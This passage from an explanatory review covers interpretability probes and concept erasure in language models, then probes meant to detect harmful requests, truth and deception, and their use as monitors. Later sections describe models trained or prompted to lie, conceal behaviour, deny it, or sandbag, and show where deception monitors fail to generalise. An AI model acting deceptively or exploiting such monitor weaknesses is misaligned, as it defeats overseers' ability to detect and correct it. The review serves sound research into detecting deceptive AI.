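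To keep later layers from rebuilding the tags, Belrose and colleagues also erased them from the input to every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, passed the edited activations to the next, fit it again there, and continued through the last layer. Doing this with INLP reduces the output to gibberish. The table gives the loss of several language models on ordinary text, in bits per byte. SAL is similar to LEACE but ignores correlations between activations.

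| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Tags erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Tags erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequencies | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

They see this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and point out that SAL alone would have overstated the effect. LEACE may overstate it too. After scrubbing, the largest Pythia model predicts text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Removing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model lose its knowledge of those frequencies, so some of the harm probably comes from giving every layer inputs unlike any it received in training.

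### What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 for words in class A and −3 or 3 for words in class B, with all four values equally common. Both classes have a mean of zero, so LEACE changes nothing. The best a linear probe trained with cross-entropy can do is give each class a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. But the activation's distance from zero separates the classes perfectly, because it is always 1 for A and 3 for B. Two hidden units can compute this distance if one outputs the size of positive values and the other outputs the size of negative values. BERT's layers contain thousands of hidden units, so BERT could still use a property that is perfectly guarded against linear probes.

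Even for linear readers, the guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy. The rule "answer B if the activation is above 2" is linear, yet it gets three of the four values right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about ranking. If A takes the values −1, −1 and 2 while B is always 0, both means are zero, but a randomly chosen B value is higher than a randomly chosen A value two thirds of the time.

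The same paper distinguishes guarding a property overall from guarding it within each class of the main task. Suppose an activation is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers of each. Women and men both average zero, but anyone who knows a person's profession can read their gender from the activation. On the biographies, LEACE reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the edited representations brought the gap back up to 0.158. This may be because gender could still be read within each profession.

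Several methods aim to erase a property so that nonlinear classifiers can't detect it either. Earlier attempts used kernels, which give a linear method access to a fixed set of nonlinear features, but erasing a property for one kernel often left it detectable with another. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduced Obliviator, a method that changes the representations gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost as it does so. Obliviator preserved more of that information in representations from more capable models, which apparently keep the property more separate from everything else.

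How much other information erasure removes depends on how entangled the property is with other features. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this on artificial data, making one feature increasingly dependent on the property while keeping others independent. Erasure made the property unreadable in every case and preserved the independent features almost perfectly, but the dependent feature became steadily harder to recover as its dependence increased. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) likewise reports that methods meant to prevent any probe from recovering a property often lose a great deal of useful information.

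Most grammatical properties are closely tied to particular words. *The* is almost always a determiner, so a perfect reader could recover its part of speech from any representation that identifies the word. Erasing part of speech completely would mean hiding the word that BERT has to predict, and its predictions would suffer whether or not it had used part of speech. Complete erasure is therefore no better suited to amnesic probing than mutual information was to comparing representations. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that an experimenter can't stop every nonlinear reader from recovering a property without damaging the representation, unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data arose, so experimenters have to decide which readers the erasure should stop.

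### Can any algorithm be found in any network?

Causal abstraction, which tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, raises the same question. Take the sentence "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", which a good language model continues with *Ann*. A possible algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person. To test for this variable, researchers proceed as follows:

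1. Train an invertible map that turns the activations at one layer into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable.
2. Run the model on the sentence above, and also on a source sentence in which the first person named is the giver.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the first run with those from the source.
4. Convert the result back into activations and let the model finish.

If the model now answers *Ben*, it has responded as the algorithm would. The test's score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

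Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted map can always get a perfect score, assuming that no layer loses information about the input, that the network solves the task, and that for each possible answer, every layer has a vector that produces it. The map can then work like an enormous lookup table that sends every swapped combination to a vector with the required answer. It needn't correspond to anything the network does with ordinary sentences.

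In practice, the maps could match the algorithm to networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues got their near-perfect matches on randomly initialized Pythia models, using sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. A linear map approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The flexible maps also matched the algorithm to models too small to learn the task.

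These results undermine the idea that interventions avoid the dispute over probe complexity. An intervention shows that changing certain activations changes the output, but if a learned map determined the change, the map rather than the model may have performed the computation.

### Replies to the triviality result

One reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build their response around this point in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem and agree that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network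 will do in new situations.

They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows in place of faces. A lookup table for shapes and faces predicts nothing about arrows. The reply gives a good reason to prefer some maps over others, although it gives no way to tell in advance which maps will generalise.

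Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some features nonlinearly, in which case a linear test would miss them.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. Suppose one activation, g, is −1 after "The man next to the counter" and 1 after "The woman next to the counter", and later layers ignore it. Another activation, n, makes the model continue with *is* when negative and *are* when positive, and it is −1 in both cases. A linear map can rewrite g and n as g and n − g without losing information. But if g in the sentence about the man is then replaced with its value from the sentence about the woman, while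 n − g is held fixed, n rises from −1 to 1 and the model continues with *are*. The test suggests that gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, which is false both in English and in the model.

*Parasite Features* found such a link between gender and verb number in a real Pythia model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The usual way to add 27 and 64 involves carrying a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9. When the researchers used the map to swap in the "no carry" value from another sum, the model answered 81 instead of 91, as if they had found where it stores the carry.

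Erasure exposed the mistake, because deleting the two dimensions that the map had found left the model 98.8% accurate at addition, close to the 99.1% it scored after random deletions. The paper notes that a network can compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't use those dimensions. It also suggests comparing directions. For real subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects lined up with the direction that changed the verb, whereas in the false cases the two were at right angles. The paper speculates that a linear probe could cause the same illusion if the direction it finds for one property happens to steer an unrelated output.

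## Do probes of large language models detect what they are named for?

A probe takes its name from its training labels. A classifier trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones becomes a "harmfulness probe", even if it has only learned to recognise words like *bomb*. Grammar probes had less of this problem. Linguists mostly agree on which words are nouns, and almost every sentence contains several parts of speech, so a classifier can't infer the tags from a text's topic. Much recent work instead probes large language models for truth, deception or harmfulness. People dispute these labels, and examples with different labels often come from different collections, with different topics and wording.

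A probe can score well on held-out examples without detecting what it is named for. If a probe for harmfulness is trained and tested on harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, it can score well by learning only to tell the collections apart.

### Harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones, taking each kind from a different dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests.

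An accuracy of 0% means the probe classified every harmful request as benign. One possible reason is that the benign training prompts were instructions and the malicious ones were mostly questions. HarmBench and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions, so a probe that had learned this difference would classify their harmful requests as benign.

Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases were nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets, mostly scoring above 95%. Wang, Wei and colleagues then had GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. Three of the models, when asked directly, classified at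 least 96% of the original prompts correctly, so they could identify harmful requests even though the probes had learned to detect something else.

Each class came from a separate dataset, which gave the probes a shortcut. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that probing itself caused this failure.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) used training data that makes the shortcut harder to use. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos trained linear probes on four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, and compared them with classifiers given only the text. The XSTest scores are for types of prompt that the classifier was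 not trained on.

The scores are AUCs (areas under the ROC curve, also written AUROC), like those of the probe for invented citations. Here a pair is one unsafe prompt and one safe prompt, and its ranking is correct if the unsafe prompt scores higher:

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / (all pairs)

If two unsafe prompts score 3 and 1 and two safe prompts score 2 and 0, the unsafe prompt scores higher in three of the four unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, means that the safe prompt scores higher more often than the unsafe one does.

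The table also gives results on OR-Bench, a collection by other authors that contains toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful. The last column shows how many of the benign prompts each probe flagged as unsafe.

| Classifier | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench | Benign OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
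| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, so they were using more than the spelling of the prompts. But that classifier only counted sequences of three to five characters, and a fine-tuned language model reading the same text might have narrowed the gap. On OR-Bench the margin was as small as 0.03. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but about a third of the benign prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect the appearance of harm. Some of these apparent mistakes may be disagreements about the labels, which come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

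### Moving a probe to a new model

Tsatsos mainly wanted to know whether a probe still works after developers modify a base model. The study applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger reasoning model, R1. Changes in AUC on XSTest ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* had found larger losses, so how well a probe holds up apparently depends on the property probed and the update.

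The probes still worked even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Part of the rotation can happen in directions that don't affect a linear probe's output.

AUC also falls slowly when the classes are well separated. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with means d′ standard deviations apart. Then

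AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81. If a 30-degree rotation reduced the separation to cos 30°, or 87%, of its original size, d′ would be 1.57 and the AUC would still be 0.87. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved.

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt, so a stable AUC can hide practical problems with a fixed threshold. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. Also, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

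### Language proficiency and grammaticality

Probes for things other than misbehaviour can also learn a dataset's quirks. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (April 2026), Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained probes to predict how well an essay's writer knows a foreign language. The essays came from nine collections in seven languages and were labelled on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. The baseline used only each essay's length and its average sentence and word lengths.

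The scores are quadratic weighted kappas, which penalise a mistake by the square of its size:

kappa = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error if the predictions were shuffled)

A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. On held-out essays from the training collections, the probes averaged 0.587, which was 0.141 above the baseline. On collections left out of training, they averaged 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline. Linear and MLP probes both did much worse on these collections.

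In the Italian collection, 96% of the essays are at level A2 or B1, so a probe could predict roughly the right level just by recognising Italian. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned features of the collections rather than a general scale of proficiency. But part of the drop may come from the test. The collections use different rating methods, and an error of the same size lowers kappa more when the essays' levels vary little. The baseline's score also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336.

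Probes for grammaticality have generalized much better. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) sampled 50,000 English sentences and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A linear probe trained to tell the originals from the copies also worked on three collections of sentences designed to test grammar. It separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more accurately than the probability the model assigned to each sentence.

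The English-trained probe also worked in other languages without further training. On Gemma 2 9B, its AUCs ranged from 0.65 in Russian to 0.83 in Swedish, while the model's sentence probabilities scored between 0.47 and 0.66 across the six languages tested. To check whether the probe was detecting plausibility, Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested it on pairs of grammatical sentences in which only one sentence was plausible. It was worse than the model's probabilities at telling them apart.

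Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. A mass-mean probe takes the average activations of the two classes, μ₁ and μ₀, and scores a sentence with centred activations x as (μ₁ − μ₀)·x. The experimenter doesn't tune any weights, so the probe has little capacity to learn the task itself. Li and Kim compared each probe with copies trained on shuffled labels, and counted it as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than theirs and the difference was at least five percentage points.

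The probes were trained on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, succeeded on 13% of the contrasts and the best model on 94%. In another test, the probes were trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. This would have sharply reduced their accuracy if they had been detecting probability, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

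Probes trained on one grammatical contrast succeeded on 56% of grammatical test sets, but also on 11% of test sets about other properties, such as truth and plausibility. Li and Kim conclude that the probes mostly detect grammaticality, mixed with a weaker signal of general acceptability.

The training data probably explain much of the difference between the proficiency and grammaticality results. When each bad sentence is a damaged copy of a good one, the topic and source can't predict the label. People also agree more about whether shuffled words are grammatical than about whether an essay belongs at B1 or B2.

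### Truth

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark applied mass-mean probes to true and false statements. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) says the result shows that these probes can transfer across some factual domains. Transfer is better evidence that a probe detects truth than a high score on one set of facts, but true statements in different domains may share other features, such as being what most texts assert.

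Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, criticised two other methods for reading a model's beliefs, one by Azaria and Mitchell and one by Burns and colleagues. They found both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, for example, misclassified negated versions of statements from their own training data. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. They did not test Marks and Tegmark's probes.

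*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to show how a truth probe can learn something other than truth. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot distinguish them. The two are always opposite in conversations with rivals, so if the probe's AUC for truth is *a* there, its AUC for the required answer is 1 − *a*.

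Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have read the truth as a bit copied from the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about the model's beliefs. It does show that a truth probe can score below chance while the truth remains easy to extract.

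Retraining a probe for every condition can create false differences too. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts for the game and trained a new probe on allies for each one. Their AUCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a different prompt and used without retraining, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 prompts. On the prompt with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly.

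### Deception

Deception is harder to label than truth because it depends on what the speaker believes and intends. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. A model that gives wrong answers to users named Alice may be following a trained reflex without planning to deceive anyone. A model playing a dishonest character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, and the model then isn't lying when it contradicts its earlier answer.

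The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The experimenter tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplies the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. A linear probe learns to tell from the reply's activations which instruction the model received. In Natarajan and colleagues' version, the probe ignores the reply's last five tokens so it can't just check whether the completed statement is true.

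The original probe had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It generalised well, since those tests were quite unlike its training data. But it also flagged some honest replies, and later work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same design on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets. The AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince others of a lie, but 0.374 on known facts that the model had an incentive to deny. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in scores, far more than the layer or the training facts. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but this choice used the test results, so the gain is an upper estimate.

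Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. A forum post, *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, reports 30 such transfer tests on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares these studies' AUCs for probes trained and tested on separate examples from the same dataset with those for probes trained on a different dataset.

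| Study | Trained on the test dataset | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | at least 0.993 on nine of ten | 0.689 on average |
| Yoo and Skapars | 0.869 to 0.950 | 0.606, 0.706 and 0.874 |
| *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* | 0.88 to 0.91 on average | 0.468 on average |

The left column shows that the activations contained enough information to separate the labels within each dataset. Yoo and Skapars looked for a part of that information that would also work on other datasets. They split the role-playing activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the 100 largest. Among these, they found sets of 8 to 15 components from which a probe trained on role-play did nearly as well on the other datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Their search used labels from the other datasets, which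 a monitor wouldn't have.

They therefore asked a language model to describe each component from example texts and judge whether it would generalise. Using only the 19 components with the best ratings raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing better directions can help, but it hasn't produced a general deception detector.

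### When a model has learned to lie

Most of these tests prompt a model to deceive. *Did You Lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, also tested models that had learned to lie through training. The researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something from users, such as knowledge of the user's gender. The models described the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers, which is evidence that the denials were lies. Researchers had no comparable evidence for most earlier models trained for such tests.

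When models were prompted to lie, the detectors that didn't read the models' written reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On models trained to lie, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell to 0.52. A new probe, which reads the activations after someone asks the model "did you lie?", fell to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected the lying models by checking that reasoning, so the comparison favours it.

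The new probe worked when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, and failed only when a model had learned to hide it in training. The older probe failed in both cases. Training a model to lie therefore seems to have stopped the new probe from working, while the older one had never generalised to this kind of lie.

### Probes as monitors

AI developers and government researchers are interested in probes as monitors partly because they take little compute to run, but their published findings are cautious. In 2026 work on probes for Google's Gemini models, Kramár and colleagues found, according to Yoo and Skapars's summary, that probes with strong scores on familiar data can generalise unevenly. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be useful as one auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will justify confident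 claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one out of reach for current methods.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, Anthropic's alignment blog, August 2026) reports a related failure in language models fine-tuned to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so these detectors weren't ordinary probes. Their AUC was 0.95 on the types of lie in their training data but 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, so replacing a probe with a more flexible detector doesn't guarantee better generalisation. A review by GPT-5 had changed about 25% of the training labels. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that classifiers for other kinds of harm may also generalise poorly.

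A monitor has to predict well on the data it will be used on, and when harmful requests are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a probe catches 80% of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 80 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its alarms will be correct. That might be good enough if a second, more expensive check follows, but not if the system blocks every flagged request.

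If a monitor stays reliable under these conditions, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the signal. Developers can retrain part of the model to make the signal easier to read, as with the adapter-based probe for invented citations. Showing that a model acts on its representation of harmfulness still requires an intervention, such as erasure or steering. Even a successful intervention wouldn't show that the probe is a good monitor, since a direction that controls behaviour might be unreliable for monitoring unfamiliar prompts.

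Recent papers often test their probes on new datasets, which is the most important check for a monitor. They include text-only baselines less consistently. The harmfulness and proficiency studies have them, but Yoo and Skapars compare their deception probes only with other probes, so their AUCs don't show how much the activations add to the visible text. Controls also vary with the property being probed. Li and Kim shuffled labels and manipulated sentence probability, while studies of reasoning need controls for position.

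These papers omit interventions more often than any other check. Tsatsos didn't run a causal test or measure whether the models refused the harmful requests. Jayabahu limits the paper's claims to what a probe measures and leaves open whether the model uses what the probe measures. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they haven't removed their best components while the model runs to test whether its deceptive behaviour depends on them.
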